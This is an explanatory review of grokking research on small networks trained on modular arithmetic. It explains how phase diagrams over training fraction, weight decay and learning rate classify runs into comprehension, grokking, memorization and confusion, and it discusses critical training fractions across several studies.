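# Phase diagrams of grokking: how training fraction, weight decay and learning rate decide whether and when a network generalizes

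## Grokking and the settings that control it

Grokking is generalization that comes long after a neural network has fitted its training data. In most training runs, accuracy on the training examples and accuracy on held-out test examples rise more or less together. In a grokking run, the network soon answers every training example correctly but does little better than guessing on the held-out ones. Its accuracy on those climbs to nearly 100% only after thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of further steps. Whether and when this happens depends on a few settings that the experimenter chooses before training. Since 2022, researchers have charted this dependence in phase diagrams, which they make by training many copies of a network over a grid of settings and colouring each grid point by the outcome.

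### The standard experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), their team at OpenAI had accidentally left a small network training far past the usual stopping point.

The task is to fill in the blanks of a table. For example, the table for addition modulo 97 gives the remainder when the sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 96 is divided by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs, and each pair with its answer is one example. The experimenter trains the network on a random part of the table and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 follows 4, or even that the symbols stand for quantities. A network can fit the training entries by memorizing each one, but that doesn't help it fill in the blanks. Random guesses are right about 1% of the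 time (1 in 97). The same format works for subtraction, division, polynomials and the composition of permutations.

Power and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer to read the left side of an equation and predict the answer. It had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. In most experiments they trained it for 100,000 steps, adjusting the weights at each step based on a batch of at most 512 examples.

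Researchers still use modular arithmetic because a run fits on a single graphics processor, which makes grids of thousands of runs practical, and because every possible example is either in the training set or available for testing. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) still describes it as a central task of the field. The networks have changed more than the task has. Besides transformers of various depths, researchers now often use multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers without attention.

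### One run from start to finish

A run that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) described in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* shows the usual course. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs, for 40,000 steps. Training accuracy went to 100% early on. The first step at which it passes a stated threshold is the memorization time, T_mem. For thousands of steps after that, held-out accuracy stayed low, and anyone watching the two accuracy curves alone would have had little reason to continue. Then, after around 10,000 steps, held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The first step at which held-out accuracy passes its own threshold is the grokking time, T_grok. The delay is the difference between the two:

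delay = T_grok − T_mem

Repeating the run with five random seeds, Nanda and colleagues saw the same sequence each time.

Both times depend on the training set-up as well as the task, so a published grokking time means little without a full description of that set-up. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) uses the same modulus (113), learning rate and weight decay as Nanda's 2023 run. It reports an average T_mem of 936 and T_grok of 1,607 over seven seeds, a delay of 671. Generalization came about six times sooner than in Nanda's run. Something other than those three settings must explain the difference, perhaps the training fraction or details of the network.

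The thresholds also differ between papers. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) uses 99% for training accuracy and 95% for held-out accuracy, while *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses 99% and 90%. The difference hardly matters when the delay is long, because held-out accuracy rises steeply once it starts to climb. A very low threshold is riskier. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) uses the first crossing of 10% for perceptrons but 80% for transformers, whose accuracy often crossed 10% early and then fell back.

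Some authors measure training time in steps and others in epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. An epoch is a single step when every step uses the whole training set, as in Nanda's run. With half of the 97 × 97 table and batches of 512, an epoch takes between nine and ten steps.

### The settings

The training fraction, f, is the share of all possible examples used for training. Papers differ in what they count as one example. Power and colleagues treat a + b and b + a as separate examples, while Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, count them as one in their simplified model of addition. Under the second rule, the 97-by-97 addition table would have 4,753 entries instead of 9,409. The same fraction can therefore represent different amounts of information in different papers.

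The learning rate, η, scales each optimizer step. The weight decay, λ, sets how strongly the optimizer shrinks the weights at every step. How the two interact depends on the optimizer.

The seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. It fixes the network's initial weights and, in many programs, the order of the batches. In Verma's *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), it also determines which half of the 9,409 pairs the network trains on, so the scatter between seeds includes the effect of different splits. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), by Bi, Zhang and colleagues, draws one split for each setting and uses it for all seeds, so the scatter reflects the initial weights and the course of optimization. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses the same seed and initial weights for every cell of a map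 for a given dataset. This makes the map look smoother, but it shows results for only one seed.

Runs at the same setting can end differently, so some authors report a grok rate, which is the share of runs that generalize when only the seed varies. For most settings, Verma trained ten networks, so a single run changes the grok rate by ten percentage points.

The training budget is the number of steps after which the experimenter stops a run and classifies it. It seldom appears as an axis of a phase diagram, but it can decide how a run is classified. In the best-known example of grokking, Power and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97 with no weight decay and a budget of a million steps. The network hardly generalized before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to finish. Under their usual budget of 100,000 steps, the same run would have counted as memorization. When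 Truong and colleagues held a network's weights at an artificially large overall size, some runs failed to generalize within the budget and seemed permanently blocked. However, the pattern of delays across their experiments suggested that these runs were slow and had been stopped too early.

### The optimizer and the decay time

Most of the experiments use the optimizer AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017). At each step it replaces every weight w as follows:

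w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·u

The second term adjusts the weight to reduce the error. Training computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and u is the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient. This division removes the gradient's overall scale, so u is typically of order one and the weight moves by roughly η per step. The first term is the weight decay, which multiplies the weight by a number slightly below one, regardless of the data.

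To see how fast the decay works alone, set u to zero. After n steps a weight that started at w₀ has become

wₙ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ w₀ ≈ e^(−ηλn) w₀

where the approximation holds because ln(1 − x) is close to −x for small x. The weight has shrunk by a factor e, to about 37% of its starting value, when ηλn = 1. That happens after

n = 1/(ηλ)

steps, which is the decay time. For the usual η = 0.001 and λ = 1, every step removes a thousandth of the weight and the decay time is 1,000 steps. Lowering λ to 0.1 stretches it to 10,000, and so does lowering η to 0.0001.

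When u is not zero, the decay time 1/(ηλ) also measures how long an old update influences the network. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates, in which each update's share shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) applied this interpretation to the training of large language models.

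The decay time gives only a nominal rate for how fast the weights shrink, because gradient updates also change the weights. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports that the weights of small transformers contracted between T_mem and T_grok at about 0.24 times the nominal rate, based on 39 runs with good fits. The decay time is still convenient for comparing runs, and it shows that a fixed step budget covers far more decay times in some parts of a map than in others. Kataria stopped every run at 150,000 steps, which is 15 decay times at the corner of the grid with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, and 13,500 at the opposite corner, with η = 0.03 and λ = 3.

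Values of λ do not carry over from one optimizer to another. Loshchilov and Hutter called their weight decay "decoupled" to distinguish it from L2 regularization, an older method that adds the decay to the gradient before the optimizer processes it. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, then divides both the gradient and the decay by the gradient's typical size, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses this coupled form with λ = 0.001, which is not directly comparable to λ = 0.001 in AdamW. The two forms can differ greatly even in simpler optimizers. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, analysed gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With coupled decay, the slow relaxation after the network fits the data takes about (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps, where β is the share carried over. With decoupled decay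 it takes about 1/(ηλ) steps, so at the common value β = 0.9 the coupled version is ten times faster.

The name "AdamW" covers two conventions for weight decay. In the 2017 paper, the decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λ at each step, without the learning rate η. Wang and Aitchison point out that the major software libraries multiply λ by η, and recent work such as *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) writes the update that way. Under the original convention, λ = 1 would erase every weight at every step, so the grokking experiments with λ = 1 make sense only under the libraries' convention.

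### What a phase diagram is, and what grokking research borrows

In physics, a phase diagram shows which state a substance takes under which conditions. For water, the axes are temperature and pressure, each point is ice, liquid or vapour, and lines mark the conditions under which two of these can coexist. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to grokking in 2022. They put two optimizer settings on the axes, trained a network at each point, and coloured the point by what the network did within the training budget: comprehension if it generalized promptly, grokking if it generalized late, memorization if it only fitted the training data, and confusion if it failed to fit even the training data. The maps have since become much finer. Pracher and colleagues trained perceptrons on an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, 7,560 combinations in all.

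Unlike water's phase diagram, which describes lasting equilibrium states, a grokking phase diagram shows the state each network had reached when training ended. Pracher and colleagues gave every network 24,000 steps and found a broad region of memorization where the product ηλ was small. Their theory implies that networks in much of that region were still progressing toward generalization, so longer training would move the region's border.

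The colours on the map depend on cut-offs, so an abrupt change of colour does not show a phase transition in the physicist's sense either, meaning a singularity in the behaviour of a very large system. If the cut-off for grokking is a delay of 1,000 steps, and the delay rises smoothly from 900 steps in one cell to 1,100 in the next, the map shows a sharp border where nothing abrupt has happened. The same can happen with a chart of a fluid. Above a certain temperature and pressure, a fluid passes from gas-like to liquid-like without any transition, but a chart coloured by whether its density is above or below a set value would still show a line.

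Bi and colleagues object to the grokking literature on the grounds that steep curves at one system size are not enough to establish a phase transition. The change must also sharpen as the system grows. To test this, they used the modulus as the system size, kept the network and optimizer fixed, and trained 50 seeds at each of ten training fractions for each of 13 prime moduli. Instead of accuracy, they measured how strongly the network's internal activity concentrates in a few directions. With larger moduli, the change along the training fraction became steeper, and the fluctuations between seeds peaked higher without levelling off. Both results are evidence against a merely smooth change, but they do not settle whether the transition is a jump or continuous. The test also covered only the training fraction, since learning rate and weight decay were held constant.

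For the other axes, "phase" is so far mostly a name for an outcome, and the questions about the maps are more practical. Where are the boundaries between outcomes as training fraction, weight decay and learning rate vary? Where networks generalize, how does the delay depend on these settings? How much of this holds for a different seed, architecture or task?

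## The four regimes and the first maps

To colour a map, an experimenter needs a rule that assigns each run to a regime. Liu and colleagues built theirs from an accuracy threshold of 90%, a training budget of 100,000 steps and a delay cut-off of 1,000 steps:

| Regime | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Held-out accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay below 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
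| Comprehension | yes | yes | yes |
| Grokking | yes | yes | no |
| Memorization | yes | no | does not apply |
| Confusion | no | no | does not apply |

### How the budget and the cut-off move the borders

Four hypothetical runs show how the rule works and how much depends on its numbers. Run A fits its training data at step 400 and generalizes at step 900. Run B also fits at step 400 but doesn't generalize until step 3,400. Run C would generalize at step 150,000 if training went on that long, and run D never gets more than 60% of its training examples right.

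| Run | T_mem | T_grok | Original rule | Budget of 200,000 steps | Cut-off of 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 900 | comprehension | comprehension | comprehension |
| B | 400 | 3,400 | grokking | grokking | comprehension |
| C | 400 | 150,000 | memorization | grokking | memorization |
| D | never | never | confusion | confusion | confusion |

Doubling the training budget changes run C's label from memorization to grokking, even though the network is the same. A larger budget can move a cell out of memorization or confusion, but runs that have already generalized keep their labels. The cut-off matters only for runs that generalize within the budget, so changing it moves only the border between comprehension and grokking.

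Pracher and colleagues predict from theory that, when weight decay λ is weak, the lowest learning rate at which a network still generalizes within T steps is proportional to 1/(λT). Doubling the number of steps should therefore halve the learning rate at the border between memorization and grokking. Near this border, chance can also determine whether a run groks within the budget of 150,000 steps. Kataria trained five networks at a nearby setting (λ = 0.1, learning rate η = 0.001), and their grokking times had a standard deviation of 18% of the mean.

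A cut-off in steps also treats fast and slow runs differently. A network that fits its data at step 20 and generalizes at step 900 counts as comprehension, even though it took 45 times as long to generalize as to fit. One that fits at step 60,000 and generalizes at step 61,500 counts as grokking, even though its two accuracy curves would rise almost together on a plot of the whole run.

Some real runs fall close to the cut-off. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a published set of training runs, includes a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, a task that Liu and colleagues also used. Its training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 93, and its held-out accuracy passed 90% at epoch 1,637. If each epoch was a single step, the delay was 1,544 steps, so the run counts as grokking under the original rule but as comprehension under a cut-off of 2,000. A second run, modulo 113, had a delay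 of 9,881 epochs and would count as grokking under either cut-off.

Other rules don't count steps. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* classifies a run that ends with high accuracy on both sets as comprehension if its held-out accuracy is at least 50% when its training accuracy reaches 95%, so a fast run and a slow run get the same label if their curves have the same shape.

### A model with two competing parts

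Liu and colleagues drew most of their maps for a toy model much simpler than a transformer. It takes two symbols, a and b, and looks up a trainable vector for each, called an embedding. It adds the two vectors and passes the sum to a decoder, a multilayer perceptron that has to turn it into the answer:

(a, b) → Dec(E_a + E_b)

The main task was adding two numbers from 0 to 9, without a modulus. Since a + b and b + a counted as one example, there were 55 examples. In the regression version, each answer had its own fixed random vector, which the decoder had to reproduce. In the classification version, the decoder picked the answer from a list. For the maps, each embedding was a single number, so the ten symbols were ten movable points on a line.

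The positions of these points decide whether the network generalizes. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both sums, so once it learns to output 14 for 6 + 8, it also outputs 14 for 5 + 9. When all ten points are evenly spaced in numerical order, this works for every pair of sums with the same answer. Because the addition of the embeddings is built into the model, it only has to learn where to place the points and which answer corresponds to each sum of embeddings.

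The decoder can also fit the training data without any such order. If the points are scattered irregularly, it can learn a separate output for each training sum, but this does not help it predict sums it has not seen. The decoder has ample capacity to memorize the training sums. In a supplementary set of maps, it had two hidden layers of 200 units, or about 46,600 parameters for 45 training examples.

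The outcome therefore depends on how fast the decoder learns relative to the embeddings. If the decoder learns much faster, it fits the training sums while the points are still scattered, and the small remaining error barely moves them. If the embeddings move quickly enough, they line up before the decoder fits the sums. To vary the two speeds independently, Liu and colleagues used separate optimizers, training the embeddings with Adam and no weight decay, and the decoder with AdamW.

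The second task was the permutation group S₃, the six ways to rearrange three objects. Combining two rearrangements gives a third, and the order matters, so the full table has 36 entries. Each embedding was a trainable 3 × 3 matrix, and the model multiplied the two matrices instead of adding vectors.

### The maps for addition and S₃

For the first map, Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder, each from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², on the regression version of addition. As expected, a fast decoder with slow embeddings led to memorization. With fast embeddings and a very slow decoder, networks generalized late because the decoder took so long to learn. Comprehension required the embeddings to learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

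The other three maps varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, with the embeddings' learning rate fixed at 0.001. They covered addition as regression (weight decay from 0 to 10), addition as classification (0 to 20), and S₃ as regression. Weight decay increases downward from zero at the top of the plots, which is easy to misread.

All three maps contain all four regimes and match in two corners, both with a fast decoder. Networks memorize at the top right, where weight decay is weak, and end in confusion at the bottom right, where it is strong. In that corner, with η = 0.01 and λ = 10, the decay time is only ten steps, so the decoder loses old updates almost as soon as it makes them. The decay time is 10,000 steps at the slow end of the same map, where η = 10⁻⁵ and λ is still 10.

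Grokking lies between comprehension and memorization on all three maps. Much of this pattern follows from the definitions, though Liu and colleagues reported it as a common feature of the tasks. Comprehension means a delay below 1,000 steps, and memorization means that the network has not generalized by step 100,000. If the delay changes gradually from one cell to the next, any path between the two regions has to cross cells with intermediate delays, which are classified as grokking. Comprehension and memorization could be adjacent only if the delay jumped suddenly or the grid were too coarse to catch the change. The width of the grokking band is more informative than its position, because a narrower band means that the delay grows faster as the settings change.

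Liu and colleagues also mapped three further settings for addition, each against the decoder's learning rate:

- **Batch size.** With a slow decoder, small batches led to grokking and large ones to comprehension. The authors attribute this to the noise that small batches add to training.
- **Initial scale of the embeddings.** Points that started closer together were more likely to reach comprehension.
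- **Weight decay on the embeddings.** It made little difference, in contrast to weight decay on the decoder.

All the toy maps rest on very little data. The addition task had 45 examples for training and 10 for testing, and S₃ had 24 and 12. "Above 90%" therefore means 10 out of 10 test examples for addition and at least 11 out of 12 for S₃, so one more correct answer can change the colour of a cell. The appendix on S₃ gives the threshold as "at least 90%", which would let a network pass the addition task with 9 out of 10. A network counts as having fitted its training data if it gets at least 41 of 45 sums right, or 22 of 24 permutations.

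The training fractions, 82% and 67%, are also well above the critical fractions Liu and colleagues found for these two tasks, roughly 40% and 50%. So when a toy network memorized, a general shortage of examples was probably not the reason.

### A transformer and handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues then repeated the exercise with a transformer on addition modulo 53, with embeddings of 256 numbers instead of one. The transformer grokked when they trained the whole network with the same optimizer settings. In one example, it fit the training data perfectly by step 1,000, when its held-out accuracy was about 10%, and its held-out accuracy reached 100% by step 20,000.

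For the transformer's map, they again used separate settings for the embeddings and the rest of the network, which they treated as the decoder. The embeddings had a fixed learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay, while the decoder's learning rate ranged from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.04 and its weight decay from 0.01 to about 30. At the highest learning rate and weight decay, ηλ is about 1.2, so under the usual software convention the decay alone would multiply each weight by −0.2 at every step, which would prevent any network from storing much.

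The same four regimes appeared in the transformer. The one difference from the toy model was that a certain amount of weight decay made the transformer generalize much sooner. Liu and colleagues suspected that the size of the embeddings was responsible, because a network with far more parameters than it needs can fit the data in many complicated ways, and weight decay pushes it toward simpler ones. They did not test this by varying the embedding size.

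Like weight decay, dropout could eliminate the delay before generalization. It randomly switches off part of the network at each training step, and at high enough rates it brought the generalization time below 1,000 steps.

The last map covers MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, rather than arithmetic. Small networks normally generalize on MNIST without any noticeable delay. To produce grokking, Liu and colleagues took the unusual steps of cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 and multiplying the initial weights by a constant, which was 9 in the run they show. The network was a three-layer perceptron with 200 units per layer. They varied the weight decay of the whole network and the learning rate of its last layer, which served as the decoder.

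They also lowered the threshold for held-out accuracy to 60%, so a network that misclassifies 39% of new digits still counts as having generalized. "Comprehension" and "grokking" therefore indicate weaker generalization on this map than on the others.

On MNIST, confusion again occupied the corner with a high learning rate and strong decay, with comprehension next to it, followed by grokking as both settings decreased. Memorization appeared where decay was weak and the last layer learned slowly, whereas on the toy maps it appeared where the decoder learned fast and had little decay. A training budget that ran out can explain this difference more easily than a decoder that learned too fast, since training is slow in this corner of the MNIST map. At the lowest settings marked on the axes (η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 10⁻⁵), the last layer's decay time is 10¹¹ steps, a million times the usual budget of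 100,000.

### The 2023 reproduction

Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023) repeated the work for a machine-learning reproducibility challenge and reported their results in *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*. They wrote their own code for all the experiments and used the original code only to check details. They needed it because the original paper left out the toy model's activation function and the batch size for MNIST, and the results depended on both.

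They reproduced the phase diagrams on the toy task. They saw similar behaviour on MNIST but disagreed with Liu and colleagues about where memorization occurs. They covered a wider range of settings and found a region of memorization that the original map had missed. They also argued that the region Liu and colleagues had labelled memorization was really grokking with an even longer delay, and they called the original MNIST findings incomplete. If they are right, the slow corner of the MNIST map is like run C in the table above.

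Shabalin and colleagues also examined whether a setting stays in the same regime when the data and initial weights change, and they proposed smooth phase diagrams that are easier to read. On the toy addition task, the regime can depend heavily on which examples are held out. Four of the 55 sums (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 8 + 9 and 9 + 9) have an answer that no other pair shares. If one of them is held out, the network never sees its answer during training and has practically no way to produce it. A random choice of ten held-out sums includes at least one of the four about 56% of the time. Under the strict threshold of 10 correct out of 10, a map based on such a split could show no comprehension or grokking at any learning rate or weight decay.

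Checking every cell with several splits and seeds took little computing time for the toy model but a lot for MNIST. Shabalin and colleagues used about half an hour of GPU time for a run of 100,000 steps and about 125 hours for the whole project. That is enough for about 250 full-length runs, roughly one for each cell of a 16 × 16 grid.

### Does grokking come from bad tuning?

Liu and colleagues concluded from grokking's position on their maps that it seems to be an undesirable phase caused by "improperly tuned hyperparameters", settings such as the learning rate and weight decay. Tuning did affect the delay in their experiments. Every map had a region of comprehension, and dropout removed the delay in the transformer. Google PAIR, a research group that trained more than a thousand small models on related tasks, also described grokking as dependent on the settings. In *Low-Dimensional and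 Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), networks trained at learning rates of 0.003 and above generalized within 1,000 steps, so quickly that fitting and generalizing overlapped.

A shorter delay does not by itself show that tuning has removed the memorizing stage, though, because the rule measures the delay in steps. If a higher learning rate made everything happen ten times faster, a network that fitted its data at step 1,000 and generalized at step 6,000 would now do so at steps 100 and 600. Its delay would fall from 5,000 steps to 500, and the cell would change from grokking to comprehension, but the network would still memorize first and take six times as long to generalize as to fit. To show that the memorizing stage is gone, an experimenter has to find that the two accuracies rise together, as they did at the high learning rates in the 2026 experiments.

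Tuning one setting also cannot make a network generalize on every task. In the same experiments, networks generalized on four operations at all six learning rates, but did not generalize at any of those rates on two other operations that were more complex. The learning rate did affect how soon networks generalized on the first four.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* offers a competing explanation, that grokking happens mainly because the training data contain too little information for the size of the model. The argument compares the set of weights that give a low error on the training examples with the set that give a low error on the held-out ones. With little data the two sets differ, so a network can settle in the first without reaching the second. They nearly coincide when there is enough data, and no choice of learning rate or weight decay can then produce a long delay.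 On this view, those settings only decide how a network moves from one set to the other. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can measure these sets in a space of so many dimensions. The authors instead counted the regimes in phase diagrams as the dataset grew.

The MNIST experiment fits both explanations. Liu and colleagues had to remove 98% of the training images to get grokking, as the data explanation would predict, but they also had to enlarge the initial weights, which is a matter of tuning. They describe the two changes together, so the map cannot show how much each contributed. The toy maps cannot settle the question either, because each uses a single training fraction. They do support the narrower claim that, for a given task, network and training set, better settings can shorten the delay to less than the cut-off if some cell of the map shows comprehension.

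## Training fraction: the threshold and the waiting time

A network that trains on most of the table generalizes almost as soon as it fits its training data. With fewer examples, held-out accuracy rises later, and with too few it doesn't rise before the run ends. Power and colleagues found long delays on all their operations when the training set was close to the smallest that still allowed generalization. Phase diagrams therefore tend to show memorization, then grokking, then comprehension as the training fraction increases.

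The border on such a phase diagram holds only for the training budget used to produce it. The critical training fraction is defined more strictly, as the fraction below which a network never generalizes, however long it trains. Experiments can show only that a network did not generalize within the budgets tried. The waiting time grows steeply as the training set shrinks, so a network that would eventually generalize is easy to mistake for one that never will.

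### Counting the relations between examples

Liu and colleagues derived a threshold for their toy model, which adds two trainable embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder. They assumed a network that has fitted its training data perfectly and whose decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs. If the training set contains both 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, the decoder outputs 2 in both cases, so the two inputs must be equal:

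E₀ + E₂ = E₁ + E₁

This places E₁ midway between E₀ and E₂. Any two training examples with the same answer force a relation of this kind. Liu and colleagues call the relation a parallelogram because four different embeddings in a plane that satisfy it are the corners of one.

If the task has only the numbers 0 to 3, two relations are enough to space the points evenly on a line. The relation above does this for the first three points. If the training set also contains 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, then E₁ + E₃ = E₂ + E₂, so E₃ has to take the next evenly spaced place. Without that second relation, E₃ could lie almost anywhere and the network would still fit its training data.

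The relations all still hold if the whole line is shifted or stretched, which leaves p − 2 degrees of freedom for them to fix among the p numbers. The points must be evenly spaced in numerical order if the training set contains at least p − 2 independent relations, but with fewer, other arrangements fit the training data equally well.

For ten numbers, the network needs eight relations. A group of k training examples with the same answer supplies k − 1 of them, so the total is the number of examples minus the number of different answers among them. Averages over random training sets drawn from the 55 possible sums are easy to calculate:

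| Training examples | Training fraction | Different answers (average) | Relations (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29% | 11.3 | 4.7 |
| 22 | 40% | 13.7 | 8.3 |
| 28 | 51% | 15.4 | 12.6 |

The average number of relations passes eight at about 40% of the data. Eight is only a minimum, because relations from different groups can duplicate each other, so whether a particular set of 22 examples fixes the line is partly luck. Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a random training set fixing the line rises sharply around a fraction of 0.4. When they trained real networks on the task, the number of steps needed to order the embeddings also changed abruptly near 0.4.

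Ordered embeddings do not guarantee correct answers, though. A random set of 22 examples misses about five of the 19 possible answers, and about a third of the held-out sums have one of those missing answers. The decoder gets these sums wrong because it was never trained on their answers. The 0.4 threshold is therefore the training fraction at which the data determine the arrangement of the embeddings, and high held-out accuracy on this small task requires a larger fraction. For addition modulo 97, the difference hardly matters because each answer belongs to 97 pairs.

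The assumption about the decoder is strong, because a large decoder can memorize by learning to give the same output for two different inputs. The argument shows when the data determine a single arrangement, but not whether training will reach it.

### A threshold that moves with the optimizer

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied a two-layer fully connected network that groks under plain gradient descent without weight decay. He also gave explicit weights with which this network solves modular addition. The architecture can therefore represent the solution, so when the network fails to generalize, the cause must lie in the data or the training.

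The grokking time rose sharply when the training fraction fell below a threshold that differed between optimizers. Networks trained with AdamW generalized from less data than those trained with plain gradient descent. Momentum and regularization (methods such as weight decay that discourage overfitting) also lowered the threshold and shortened the grokking time. The counting argument does not account for these effects, because its threshold depends only on the training examples.

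The optimizers may have different critical fractions, or some may just be slower. Gromov could not rule out that plain gradient descent would generalize at a training fraction of about 0.2 after an extremely long run. Runs near the threshold take so long that experiments can hardly determine its value.

Gromov also found that the critical fraction falls as the modulus grows, and he expected it to depend on how the experimenter picks the training examples. For some operations, networks failed to generalize even with most of the data. Power and colleagues trained transformers on up to 95% of the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 and saw no generalization within their training budget. Gromov's network also failed to generalize with 90%.

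### Does weight decay move the threshold?

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give a different account of the threshold in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They suppose that a network can fit the training data with either of two mechanisms, or circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that needs smaller weights to give the correct answer the same score.

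A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each additional example it stores. A generalizing circuit already handles new examples, so its weights don't need to grow. Memorizing therefore takes smaller weights than generalizing when there are very few examples, and larger weights when there are many. The critical dataset size is the point where both circuits need equally large weights. Since it depends on how the two circuits compare, it should not change with the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. Stronger decay could still shorten the wait before the network generalizes.

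To test this, Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the full table for addition modulo 113 until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on a small part of it. They predicted that held-out accuracy would collapse if that part was below the critical size, because memorizing would then be more efficient than generalizing. Accuracy did collapse, which they call ungrokking, and the curves of final accuracy against dataset size nearly coincided for different strengths of weight decay. The drop was also independent of weight decay for most of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks they tested.

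Sweeps that train networks from scratch seem to contradict the prediction. Bi and colleagues mapped training fraction against weight decay for addition modulo 113, and the border of the grokking region shifted with weight decay. Power and colleagues had already found that, on a permutation task, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes they tried.

But these borders were measured within a fixed number of training steps, so weight decay can move them simply by changing the speed of training. At the learning rate of 0.0005 that Bi and colleagues used, 40,000 steps cover 20 decay times if λ = 1, but only two if λ = 0.1. A network with weak decay could therefore fail to generalize within the step limit at a training fraction where it would do so with more training.

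A fair test from scratch would take a very long time. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples each, about 12% to 16% of the table. The held-out accuracy of one network, trained on 1,532 examples, reached about 55% after 8 million steps, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Those 18 million steps are 18,000 decay times at the paper's default settings. If the speed is proportional to λ, the same run at λ = 0.1 would take 180 million steps.

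So the sweeps neither confirm nor refute the prediction. The best evidence for it is still the ungrokking experiment, but that result is also complicated by how the networks were trained. A network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach roughly 70% held-out accuracy, while networks that had already generalized kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If there were one critical dataset size, these numbers should match. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is "oversimplified", because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

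### Coverage and modulus in a very small transformer

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured thresholds as grok rates in a two-layer transformer with only 11,856 parameters, which represents each symbol by 16 numbers. Its developers had pretrained it on 500,000 tokens of web text, after which it still scored at chance on standard benchmarks. Ootani then trained it on modular arithmetic written out in digits.

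The main tasks take four digits from 0 to 9, so there are 10,000 possible inputs. Ootani calls the training fraction "coverage" and counts a run as a success if its best held-out accuracy reaches 70%, whatever the delay. On the simpler task (a + b) mod 10, training accuracy was only slightly ahead of held-out accuracy, so some of the successful runs may be closer to comprehension than to grokking. These are the results for the four-digit tasks:

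| Task | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a·b + c·d) mod 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (a·b + c·d) mod 9 | not run | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (a·b + c·d) mod 10 | not run | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)·(c + d) mod 10 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The threshold is near 10% for modulus 7 and between 20% and 40% for modulus 10. Three to five seeds per cell are too few to locate either threshold more precisely, so Ootani repeated the key comparison with ten.

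With 2,000 training examples (20%), all ten networks succeeded on both formulas at modulus 8. At modulus 10, four of ten succeeded on the sum of products and three of ten on the product of sums. Raising the modulus from 8 to 10 lowered the success rate by 60 to 70 percentage points, while changing the formula shifted it by at most ten, well within the noise for ten seeds. With 3,000 examples, at least nine of ten networks succeeded in every case.

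Ootani concludes that the number of possible answers matters more than the structure of the formula. However, the modulus also changes how many inputs are distinct. Modulo 7, the digits 7, 8 and 9 are equivalent to 0, 1 and 2, so the 10,000 inputs contain only 7⁴ = 2,401 distinct cases, compared with 10,000 modulo 10. A thousand examples are 10% of the inputs either way, but they can cover a much larger share of the distinct cases modulo 7. This, rather than the number of answers, could explain part of the effect.

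On a smaller task, (a·b + c) mod M with 1,000 inputs, every network trained on 60% of the inputs succeeded for moduli up to 8, but only half did for modulus 9 and 30% for modulus 10. When networks trained on 30% of the inputs, success no longer declined steadily as the modulus grew. None of ten networks succeeded for modulus 5, while all ten did for modulus 6. Ootani attributes this irregularity to moduli that divide 10 evenly, which gives the digits an extra pattern.

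These results are the opposite of Gromov's, where the critical fraction fell as the modulus grew. But the experiments are not equivalent, because a larger modulus in Gromov's task also makes the table larger, so the same fraction contains more examples of each answer. Ootani's table has a fixed size, so with a larger modulus the same fraction contains fewer examples of each answer.

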